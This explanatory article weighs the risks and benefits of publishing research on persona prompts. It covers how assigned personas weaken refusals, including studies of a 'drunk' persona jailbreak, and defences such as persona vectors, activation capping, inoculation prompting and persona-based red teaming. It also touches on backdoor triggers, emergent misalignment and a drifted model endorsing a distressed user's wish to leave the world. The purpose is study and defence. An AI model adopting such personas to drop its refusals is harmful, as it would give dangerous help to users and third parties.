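# The dual-use risks of publishing persona-prompt methods for language models

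## What are persona prompts, and why is research on them dual-use?

A persona prompt instructs a language model to answer as a given character, role or kind of speaker, such as a patient chemistry tutor or a retired fisherman filling in a questionnaire. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Besides tone, a persona can change the opinions a model expresses and how carefully it handles private information, and sometimes the model complies with a request it would normally refuse.

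Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (separate AI systems that block requests or answers they judge harmful), restrict accounts and monitor use. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

Research is dual-use when its results can serve harmful as well as beneficial ends. The term is familiar from the life sciences, where an experiment that helps vaccine makers may also help someone who wants to spread a disease. Persona research is dual-use because researchers study, among other things, what keeps a model's default character in place, and most of what they learn is also relevant to dislodging it.

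### How a language model comes to have a persona

Developers train a chatbot's model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next stretch of text in a vast collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting such text well requires some representation of the people in it. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, a model needs to represent how he talks and what he wants, and to continue a forum quarrel it needs to represent each participant's goals and habits. In one of their examples, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and the model, with no training beyond prediction, continues the story by having him write a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues call the characters that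 a model can simulate this way personas.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona somewhat more strictly, as the set of traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has a single persona, because their values stay the same when the situation changes.

After pre-training, the model has no character of its own. Early developers made it act something like an assistant by formatting the input as a transcript between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's next turn. One version from 2021 began with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. Developers now add a second phase, post-training, in which they adjust the model's parameters to make the Assistant's turns more helpful and accurate and less harmful. According to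 Marks and colleagues, this phase selects one character from those the model already has and refines it, while the others remain available.

Some evidence from inside the models supports this. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text, and researchers can find patterns in them that correspond to character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these patterns appear within the first 0.22% of the pre-training of OLMo-3, an open model. Post-training changes how strongly they show but doesn't erase them. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that models with only pre-training encode emotion as well as their post-trained versions do.

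Neither finding proves the general account, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* still treats as a hypothesis. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is original and are unsure how complete it is. They also warn of a bias in the evidence, since patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than what post-training adds.

A persona prompt, then, asks for a different character from the same stock. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) puts this in a formula:

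$$E_p(\theta; c, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}[s_p(x, y)]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, c is the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), x is the situation, and y is an answer that the model π produces. The score s measures how strongly an answer displays persona p, and E is the average score over many answers. With the same θ, this average can be close to zero when c is the default Assistant prompt and high when c explicitly asks for p. A developer who tests a model only in its default persona therefore learns little about its other personas.

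### Why refusals can weaken

If post-training mostly teaches a model what the Assistant is like, then refusing harmful requests is partly a trait of the Assistant. When a prompt asks for a speaker with different traits, the model's training to refuse can conflict with its prediction of what that speaker would say. Developers train models to keep refusing whatever part they play, so changing the persona weakens refusals in some models and for some characters, but has no noticeable effect in other cases.

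Other jailbreaks use strings of near-gibberish, found by automated search, that make some models comply. Marks and colleagues doubt that these strings depict any character. They think the strings corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant.

Developers also have reason to study personas because a model's persona can change without an attacker. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others in which emotional conversations moved models away from their Assistant character. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a more public case in which xAI's chatbot Grok, for a brief period, sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments.

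A persona prompt changes the character a chatbot plays. People often confuse this with a false identity, which is a claim users make about themselves. Someone who falsely writes that she is a toxicologist wants the model to believe something about her, but has not asked it to be anyone else.

The difference affects how to fix the problem. A model that answers someone who falsely claims to be a toxicologist may be working as its developer intended, because a real toxicologist should get an answer. The fix is to verify users or limit what unverified users can obtain. A model that stops refusing because a prompt assigned it a reckless persona has lost a safeguard that should hold no matter who is asking. A single message can combine a false claim about the user with a reckless persona for the model.

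### Why developers cannot simply forbid personas

Banning persona prompts would close off this route, but it would also prevent much of what people use chatbots for. Language learners practice with a model that plays a shopkeeper, tutoring services want a teacher who gives hints without revealing the solution, and novelists need convincing villains. Social scientists ask models to answer questionnaires as members of a particular population, for instance to test a survey before paying human respondents. Simulating people is an active research field. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) is part of it and cites a persona-based conversation model from 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released.

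Companies use persona prompts when they give their website chatbots a name, a manner and a list of things to talk about. Salil Kanhere, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), said in Information Age's *UNSW researchers got AI 'drunk'* that many firms now let customers contact them through chatbots, and that some may also use chatbots in their internal systems.

A ban on persona prompts would also be hard to define, because even "Answer briefly, like a colleague in a hurry" sets a mild persona, and the default Assistant is a persona too. Developers want a model that will play nearly anyone and refuse the same requests in every role. To check for this, they have to test the model in different roles, including unpleasant ones.

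### Toxicity in persona-assigned ChatGPT

The first large test of this kind was *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), from March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers used the system prompt to assign the model 90 personas: 69 historical figures, including politicians, dictators, journalists and athletes; 12 common names from six countries; and 9 bare descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person". For each persona, they requested remarks about more than 120 subjects, including religions, professions and countries, and had the model complete 2,000 sentence fragments from an existing dataset. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the resulting outputs, just over 500,000 in total, from 0 to 1, based on roughly how hurtful or abusive each one was. For every pairing of persona and subject, the researchers kept the most toxic of five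 attempts.

The model's remarks had an average toxicity score of 0.11 without a persona, 0.06 as "a good person" and 0.62 as "a bad person". The average was 0.40 for dictator personas and 0.15 for businessperson personas. The model was also more likely to respond to prompts inviting toxic remarks when it played "a bad person", with a probability of 0.96 compared with 0.13 without a persona.

ChatGPT's toxicity varied with the reputation of the persona it was given. Deshpande and colleagues asked an older, closely related OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "good" or "bad", and the ratings correlated with the measured toxicity at 0.7. This is what one would expect if a persona prompt leads the model to imitate a character from its training text.

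The numbers need some discounting as measures of danger. Most of the requests asked for something negative, and a model that is rude when told to be a bad person saying something bad is partly following instructions. Average toxicity across personas was 0.28 when the request was for something bad and 0.17 when the wording was neutral, though more than 8% of the answers to neutral requests still scored above 0.5. The study also did not test whether personas make a model give practical help with a crime, which is a different matter from insults. The model is more than three years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

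Deshpande and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training technique that uses human ratings to steer the model, had fixed toxic behaviour only superficially. They called for public specification sheets that would include toxicity stress tests, much as manufacturers print load limits for electronic parts.

### Models that write like drunk people

A recent study, *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026), goes beyond rudeness to compliance with harmful requests. It examines whether models that imitate drunk writing also pick up the indiscretion that people associate with drink. The study had been public since January when UNSW publicised it on 28 September 2026 in a release titled *Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots* (Mackey-Laws, 2026).

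The researchers used three methods to make the models write as if drunk. The first was a persona prompt, the only one of the three that leaves the model itself unchanged. The second was fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen body of text, here about 57,000 messages from a forum on drinking and a site that collects late-night texts. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model was rewarded whenever a classifier judged its output to sound drunk. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, two of Meta's Llama models and one model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's automatic checks blocked the attempt to fine-tune GPT-3.5 but allowed the same procedure for GPT-4.

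The researchers tested compliance with harmful requests using JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 requests in ten categories, and had another language model judge the answers. With the persona prompt alone, compliance ranged from 21% for GPT-4 to 90% for the Mistral model; fine-tuning raised GPT-4's rate to 41%. They tested privacy using ConfAIde, a benchmark of short stories in which one person confides in another and the model must judge whether the secret may be shared. GPT-4 wrongly approved of sharing it in 6% of stories by default, 54% with the drunk persona and 75% after fine-tuning. *“Drunk” AI is terrible at keeping secrets* (Markovic, 2026), an article on the trade site Help Net Security, retells an example in which a fine-tuned model approved of exposing a colleague for a bonus on the grounds that businesses are about making money.

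The defences gave mixed results. One defence tries several slightly altered versions of a request and goes by the majority outcome. It cut the fine-tuned Mistral model's compliance from 74% to 14%, but it did not help with the same model under the persona prompt, where compliance went from 90% to 93%. It substantially raised compliance in one Llama model under the persona prompt. A defence validated against one kind of jailbreak may not work against another, and a developer would have to test for this.

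It is less clear than the headlines suggest how much of this is due to drunkenness. The tables for harmful requests give no rate for the same models without a persona, so readers cannot work out how much the prompt added. Shetty and colleagues did test two comparison prompts, one for a sober but uninhibited speaker and one that asked only for typing errors. On GPT-3.5, the rate was 45% with the drunk persona, 35% with the sober speaker and 26% with typing errors alone. On the older Llama model, it was 31% with the drunk persona and 44% with typing errors alone.

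Fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue with inserted typos gave similar results. It had less effect than drunk text on both Llama models and more on Mistral's. Surface noise and loosened inhibition may work in combination, as the paper concludes. But a habit of misspelling is hardly a persona by the definition in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, and part of the effect may come simply from the text being unusual. With 100 requests per condition, a ten-point gap is also hard to distinguish from chance.

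The privacy result, GPT-4's increase from 6% to 54%, measures its judgments about whether sharing is acceptable. The rate at which its replies actually revealed the secret was already 100% without a persona and fell to 97% with one.

All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and the tests used single English messages. Aditya Joshi, a co-author, told the university that AI "shouldn't be trusted as much as the companies want you to". The data support the narrower claim that an apparently cosmetic change to how a model writes can come with a change in what it refuses. A business that retrains a model on its house style would be wise to rerun its safety tests afterwards.

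### Information hazards and levels of detail

Both studies show developers where to look, and other readers can use the same information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls this kind of problem an information hazard, which he defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes misinformation. Bostrom catalogues the ways knowledge can cause harm but does not weigh those harms against the benefits, so calling a finding an information hazard does not imply that anyone should withhold it.

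Three of his categories bear on persona research. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics: a general notion may be all the guidance that a capable person requires, and a bare demonstration that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who means harm faces a large number of possible avenues, and a publication that singles out a promising one saves that person the search. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression can have the same effect, because a visible attempt to hide an idea advertises its value. (He also lists a "template hazard", which concerns bad role models and has nothing to do with prompt templates.)

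Whether to publish is therefore too coarse a question. Researchers who find a weakness in how a model handles personas can release any of four things:

- the fact that the weakness exists;
- an outline of how it works;
- the exact prompts;
- a tool that generates such prompts.

Reporting that a weakness exists mainly creates an attention hazard, though demonstrating it may also encourage attackers. The report helps developers only a little, since they cannot reproduce the problem from it. An outline of the method is an idea hazard, but it also lets developers design tests. Exact prompts are a data hazard in Bostrom's terms. Developers can use them to confirm the fault and check the repair, and attackers can use them without writing anything themselves. Exact prompts can also stop working. An older, widely copied persona jailbreak that Shetty and colleagues include for comparison had a 0%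 success rate on all three models for which they give a figure. A prompt generator is harder to defend against, because it can produce new prompts after a developer has dealt with the old ones. Shah and colleagues had already automated the writing of persona prompts in 2023, calling the method persona modulation.

It can be easy to get from the outline of a persona method to an exact prompt. Deshpande and colleagues noticed that the wording of their persona instruction made little difference to the results, so withholding it would have given little protection once readers knew the idea. The drunk-language paper prints its prompt and links to its data and code, but that prompt came from a public collection on the web, so printing it again created almost no new data hazard. The paper did add an attention hazard, because it printed success rates next to the prompt and received a round of press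 coverage eight months later.

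## How does research on personas make models safer?

Persona research helps developers measure traits inside a model, keep its default character stable, limit how further training changes that character, and test how the model behaves in different roles. Developers needed real jailbreak prompts to build some of these defences, but for others they needed only an understanding of how a model represents a character. Papers can therefore withhold exact prompts with little loss to the defences that never used them.

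### Persona vectors

Researchers treat the list of a model's activations at any moment as a point in space. In 2025 Runjin Chen and co-authors, in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, introduced an automatic way to find the direction in that space that corresponds to a trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the procedure starts from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. The trait might be sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The model answers questions both with the trait and without it, and the persona vector is the difference between the two average states:

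$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Suppose a state had only two numbers, which average (4, 1) when the model flatters and (1, 1) when it does not. Then v, the difference between these averages, is (3, 0), because only the first number varies with flattery.

To monitor a model, a developer computes the projection of its current state onto the vector, which measures how far the state lies in that direction. The developer scales v to length 1, multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the state, and adds the results. In the example, v becomes (1, 0). A state of (3.5, 2) has a projection of 3.5, close to the flattering average, while (1.2, 2) has a projection of 1.2 and looks ordinary.

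Developers can take this reading during a conversation, or after fine-tuning to see whether the model's character has changed. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues note in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) that Chen and co-authors detected such shifts after fine-tuning. The reading could also help developers screen a planned training set. They would compute the projection for each example and inspect those that score unusually high. Lu and colleagues similarly propose tracking how different training data moves a model among its possible characters.

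Researchers can make the measurement before a chatbot is finished. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that vectors extracted very early in the pre-training of Apertus-8B, an open model, still steer the finished chat version.

Auditors can also use persona vectors to learn how training has changed someone else's model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that for a clinician persona, a model's natural tendencies matched what experts considered desirable on 16 of 17 traits. The paper concludes that persona vectors are more useful for describing a model's tendencies than for adjusting them. It is still unknown whether these descriptions remain accurate after fine-tuning.

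### Steering a trait during training

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. The direct method subtracts some multiple of the persona vector while the model writes. Chen and co-authors also proposed preventative steering, in which the developer *adds* the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Fine-tuning on examples full of flattery, for instance, would normally adjust the model's parameters towards flattery. When the added vector already supplies the flattery, the parameters don't have to change as much to match the examples.

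Chen and Arditi later recommended the preventative version because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how this version affects refusals. They fine-tuned three open models, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), and raised the strength of the added vector in steps from 0 to 3. At each step they ran HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest, three published tests of compliance with harmful requests.

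The hallucination vector affected refusals more than it affected hallucination. Between the lowest and highest strength, HarmBench compliance fell from 61% to 22% on Llama, from 72% to 4% on the smaller Qwen model and from 91% to 6% on the larger one. The hallucination score stayed at 70% or above on all three. The Qwen models looked worse on XSTest, where compliance levelled off at roughly 25–30% on the smaller and 37–43% on the larger.

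In the sycophancy experiments, steering improved some safety scores and worsened others. On Llama, HarmBench compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the larger Qwen model, StrongREJECT improved slightly, from 67% to 61%, but XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any of these series, so a developer who tracked only exam scores would have missed the changes in safety.

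The large drops are less impressive than they look, because training on hallucination data had already damaged the models' refusals. At zero steering strength, Llama complied with 61% of HarmBench requests after training on hallucination data, compared with 8% after training on sycophancy data. Much of the apparent safety gain may come from repairing that damage. Tang and colleagues also ran each setting only once and gave no confidence intervals, so the small sycophancy shifts are hard to interpret. Their recommendation to check steering against several safety tests still seems sound.

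To build a persona vector, researchers need a description of the trait and access to the model's activations, but no jailbreak prompts. They use harmful requests only afterwards, as a test.

### The assistant axis

A persona vector tracks one trait. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default Assistant character, regardless of which character it has taken on. They used three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

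The team wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. An automatic judge discarded answers that did not fit the role, and the researchers averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers to get one vector per role. They then applied principal component analysis to these vectors, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

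The main direction was similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. Consultants and reviewers were towards one end, and bards and ghosts were towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the extreme of the consultant end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average default state minus the average of all the role vectors, which gives nearly the same direction.

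The axis seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers applied it to two models that had only been pre-trained and had them complete sentences about their purpose, supportive jobs such as therapist and consultant appeared more often in the completions. This fits Marks and colleagues' account of post-training.

### Drift away from the Assistant

To see when models leave their default Assistant character, the researchers had other AI systems play users in simulated conversations, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the Assistant character. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them steadily away from it, although the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak.

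A model's position depended mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. In one conversation, the user gave Qwen the role of a criminal information broker, then asked ordinary how-to questions. These questions brought the model back into the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found a similar pattern in long dialogues. Models with an assigned persona at first answered more harmful requests than models without one, but their refusal rate moved back towards normal as the dialogue went on.

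Distance from the Assistant is only a rough guide to danger. Its correlation with harmful answers one turn later was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. States near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, a stronger finding which suggests that keeping the model there would make it safer.

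### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which leaves the model alone while it stays in its usual range and corrects it when it moves outside. At each chosen layer, or stage of processing, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here h is the model's state, v is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the state onto the axis, and τ is the threshold.

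If the threshold is 1.5 and the projection is 3.0, the difference is 1.5. The smaller of 1.5 and 0 is 0, so the state doesn't change. If the projection is 0.5, the difference is −1.0, so h becomes h + 1.0v and the projection rises to 1.5. Despite the name, this version sets a floor on the projection, which prevents the model from becoming too unlike the Assistant.

Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula turns the floor into a ceiling, which is useful when a developer wants less of a direction. With the same threshold of 1.5, a projection of 3.0 is 1.5 too high, so h becomes h − 1.5v. A projection of 0.5 does not change. In both versions, only the part of the state along v changes.

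The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in 912,000 sample answers, about where ordinary Assistant answers lie. Capping a single layer did too little, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and some settings raised them slightly.

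Capping also helped in conversations that had drifted without any attack. In one, Llama endorsed a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, its replies acknowledged the danger and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. A few such replays only illustrate the effect, since a real user's messages would have changed in response to the new answers.

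The 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose their settings using the same jailbreaks they used to measure the result. Even a 60% reduction would leave about two in five of the harmful answers. None of the models tested was a frontier model, and none did extended reasoning before answering. Lu and colleagues say that using capping in real products is an open challenge.

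A threshold set in English may also fail in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that Qwen's English thresholds do not transfer. If a model's ordinary answers in some language lie below the English floor, capping alters them unnecessarily. If they lie far above it, the model can drift a long way before capping takes effect.

Keeping a model near its default character may also work best when combined with directly strengthening refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested role-play jailbreaks with separate directions for refusal and for the assigned persona. Strengthening refusal alone left 38.0% of the attacks successful, and suppressing the persona alone left 79.5%. Doing both lowered the rate to 17.5% without adding refusals of harmless requests. A persona jailbreak apparently switches off refusal,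 and the assigned character also keeps pulling the answer back towards compliance.

Building the axis required only ordinary role prompts of the kind a novelist might write. To choose the threshold and layers, Lu and colleagues also needed attack prompts, which they took from a dataset of persona jailbreaks by Shah and colleagues. Without attack prompts, someone who knew the mechanism could build the axis but would have trouble deciding how tightly to cap it.

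### Inoculation prompting

Steering and capping require access to a model's activations, but inoculation prompting only requires editing the training data. Customers can therefore use it on a model whose internals they cannot see. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each training example, fine-tuned the model, and then removed the instruction. The model showed much less of the trait than one trained on the same examples without the instruction.

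In their simplest experiment, they used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns to do both. When every training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model afterwards answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

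Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the training examples less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish is already likely to answer in Spanish, so training on Spanish answers should do little to change how it speaks in general. Preventative steering relies on much the same logic but uses a vector instead of an instruction.

The technique matters more for emergent misalignment. Earlier work found that a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, can start behaving badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by expressing hostility to humanity. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model picks up signs of malice in the data and shifts its whole character. They tested an instruction describing the assistant as malicious on three datasets: insecure code, examples of cheating on a task's scoring, and harmless but eccentric opinions about art and music. The same instruction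 greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour in all three.

Inoculating the model in this way did not stop it from writing insecure code. The instruction targeted the wider change in character, so the training data still taught the narrow bad habit.

Inoculation also worked against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when it appears in a message. The researchers trained a model on 6,000 insecure code examples that contained a trigger and 6,000 secure ones without it. An instruction that mentioned bad behaviour in response to "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger, even though it did not identify the trigger or the insecure examples. Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

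The instruction has to describe the trait. For insecure code, a general description of malice and a specific description of faulty code both worked, but a closely matched instruction that left out the fault did not. Small changes in wording also mattered, with instructions that mentioned malice working better than ones that mentioned only evil.

Tan and colleagues found that some other system prompts brought the trait back relatively easily, so a developer who uses inoculation still needs safeguards against persona prompts. Inoculating against one habit can also interfere with learning another. GPT-4.1 was worse at learning to write in capital letters when it was inoculated against writing in Spanish, though a smaller Qwen model did not have this problem. The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, but other researchers have reported encouraging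 results with a similar method in reinforcement learning.

Inoculation depends less on attack research than the other defences do. Its users need to identify and describe the unwanted trait, but they do not need a prompt that has defeated a safeguard.

### Red teaming with varied personas

Red teaming means attacking a system to find and fix its weaknesses. Companies often hire people for this, and what the testers find depends partly on who they are. Automated red teaming uses a language model to rewrite a stock of test prompts repeatedly, which is cheaper but tends to produce variations on a few themes. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave the rewriting model a persona to broaden the range of prompts, while the model being tested kept its default character.

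Some of the personas were experts at attacking AI systems, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. In some runs the researchers wrote the persona, and in others a program generated a new one to suit each test prompt. The researchers started from up to 150 harmful requests in the published HarmBench collection and produced 2,000 test prompts for each condition.

The existing method, without personas, drew unsafe answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o on 11% of test prompts. Adding a persona raised this to between 13% and 28%, and expert personas generally produced the higher rates. The expert personas that the researchers wrote made the prompts more alike in wording, while the ordinary-user personas that the program generated made them more varied. Varied prompts help developers because a fix based on a hundred near-copies of one failure may correct only that failure.

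Deng and colleagues overstate the result slightly. They write that every persona added to the existing method improved both of their success measures, but in their own table, the share of rounds with at least one success fell from 44% to 40% with one ordinary-user persona. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, and no human checked its judgments. The researchers acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypes and cannot stand in for people with the relevant experience.

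The study also did not test whether retraining a model on the failures it found would make the model safer, so the evidence that persona-based red teaming improves safety is indirect. A follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), adds a tool that lets developers and policymakers choose the personas themselves.

This defence can start with public material, but it produces attack prompts. These prompts are useful to the tested model's developer and could be useful to other people for other purposes.

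### Teaching a model to refuse in character

Companies that offer chatbots based on fictional characters often fine-tune a model on the character's dialogue. In *Beware of Your Po!*, named after the amiable hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects refusals by training 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each on a different character. The average refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 75%. The drop was larger for villains than for heroes.

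Their remedy, called SaRFT, starts by scoring the training data. It compares the original model with two prompted versions of itself: one told to play the character, and one also told to ignore safety. For a training example with question x and answer y, the two scores are

$$R = \log \pi_{c}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{0}(y\mid x), \qquad U = \log \pi_{d}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{0}(y\mid x)$$

where π is the probability that a version of the model gives the answer. The subscript 0 marks the original model, c the version playing the character, and d the version also told to disregard safety. The method flags an example when the unsafe score U is higher than the role score R. If playing the character makes a line twice as likely and ignoring safety makes it three times as likely, the method flags the line. The flagged lines stay in the training set, but an added penalty keeps the model's behaviour on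 them close to the original.

The researchers tested the method on ten characters and three models. The table gives average refusal rates over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before role training | After ordinary role training | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

After SaRFT, the models played their characters about as well as they did after ordinary role training. SaRFT reduced the loss of resistance to known jailbreaks but did not prevent it. Llama refused 79% of these jailbreaks before any role training, 46% after ordinary role training and 62% after SaRFT. The method used a character profile and a general unsafe instruction, and Zhao and colleagues needed published jailbreaks only for testing.

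Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, aimed for a model that refuses the same requests in every role. Formally, the probability of a safe answer to a harmful request q should be about the same with any persona p as with none:

$$\pi(y_{\text{safe}} \mid p, q) \approx \pi(y_{\text{safe}} \mid q)$$

One part of the system searches for personas that weaken a model's refusals, and another trains the model to resist them. The training takes the model's answer without a persona as a fixed target and penalises the model when its answer with a persona differs. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

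Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can only refuse or comply, and that it refuses 98% of the time without a persona. If it refuses only 40% of the time with one, the penalty for the difference is about 0.81. If training raises that to 95%, the penalty falls to about 0.01. The teacher, which is the model without a persona, is fixed, so training pulls the role towards the safe behaviour and never the reverse.

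The average success rate of persona attacks fell from 60.1% to 5.4% on a Qwen model and from 30.2% to 5.2% on a Llama model. Scores for harmless role-playing hardly changed. However, the models also refused more harmless requests, with the refusal rate rising from 5.4% to 9.1% on Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% on Llama.

Most of the gain remained when Li and colleagues removed the penalty and kept the rest of the training. Attack success still fell to 9.9% on Qwen and 7.2% on Llama. Exposure to many hostile personas, paired with good answers, seems to account for much of the improvement. The test personas came from a search against a different model, so the scores are weak evidence of how the defended model would hold up against an attacker who searches it directly for weaknesses.

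The search for personas reused prompt templates from a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on generating persona jailbreaks automatically, and the defensive training then used personas it found. Publishing the templates clearly helped, although a private copy would have served the same purpose.

### Narrow repairs and limits of training

Developers who know of a specific attack may repair a model too narrowly. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) started from a public jailbreak that rewords requests and does not involve personas. They located the parts of each model that respond to it, then fine-tuned the model to refuse while temporarily dampening those parts. On a Llama model, the attack's success rate fell from 42% to 8%, but refusals on a set of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious rose from 28.9% to 66.8%.

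*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a safety-minded role into the model's parameters, in response to earlier evidence that prompting a model with a good persona gives limited protection.

Further training can still erode a trained character. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied models that were trained to follow certain rules, then rewarded for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way. Halfway through the second stage, they gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the same base model without character training. By the end, the two rates were about equal. Character training had delayed the harmful behavior, which could help a developer who is monitoring the process and can stop it.

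### Reversibility and the researchers' reasons for publishing

When a model's weights are open, people can take a steering direction that strengthens refusal and use it to weaken refusal instead. People who can use a model only through a company's website cannot alter its activations, so this concern applies mainly to open-weight models. Most of this research also uses those models, because outside researchers need access to the internals too.

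Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used the same method to make open models both easier and harder to jailbreak. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal state to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, then used the classifiers to guide changes to that state. The defensive changes worked about as well as safety fine-tuning and required no retraining. The classifiers often failed on kinds of jailbreak that were not in their training data, which suggests that defences built from known attacks may miss new ones.

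Kirch and colleagues write that they aim to understand how jailbreaks succeed, rather than to improve attacks or defences. Lu and colleagues want to encourage training and steering methods that tie models more firmly to a coherent character, and they released their code and full transcripts of their case studies. Tan and colleagues hope to lay a foundation for the science of how models generalise from training.

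The red-teaming researchers give more practical reasons. Deng and colleagues say they are making their code public to support researchers, practitioners and policymakers who test AI systems. Zhao and colleagues want to raise awareness of the risks of role-playing chatbots. They cite the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become obsessed with an AI character, but note that no definitive evidence links the chatbot to his death.

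Li and colleagues built both an attack method and a defence. In their impact statement, they say that exposing the limits of existing safeguards should help make systems more reliable and trustworthy, but they do not discuss how others might use the search method.

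## Does publishing a method help attackers more than defenders?

Attackers may learn a way past a safeguard from a published persona method, and developers may learn what to repair. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for judging which side gains more from a piece of AI research. It was written after an argument about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics used arguments from software security to reply that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy gives poor protection. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released it to show that withholding it was futile.

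Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether these arguments hold outside software. They consider only how publication affects misuse, not its other benefits, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories. A paper that does slightly more harm than good by that measure may therefore still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have obtained its contents anyway, a possibility Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover the method themselves or learn it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe don't count the possibility that attackers would read it in another research group's paper, because then every group could use the others to justify publishing. They suggest researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

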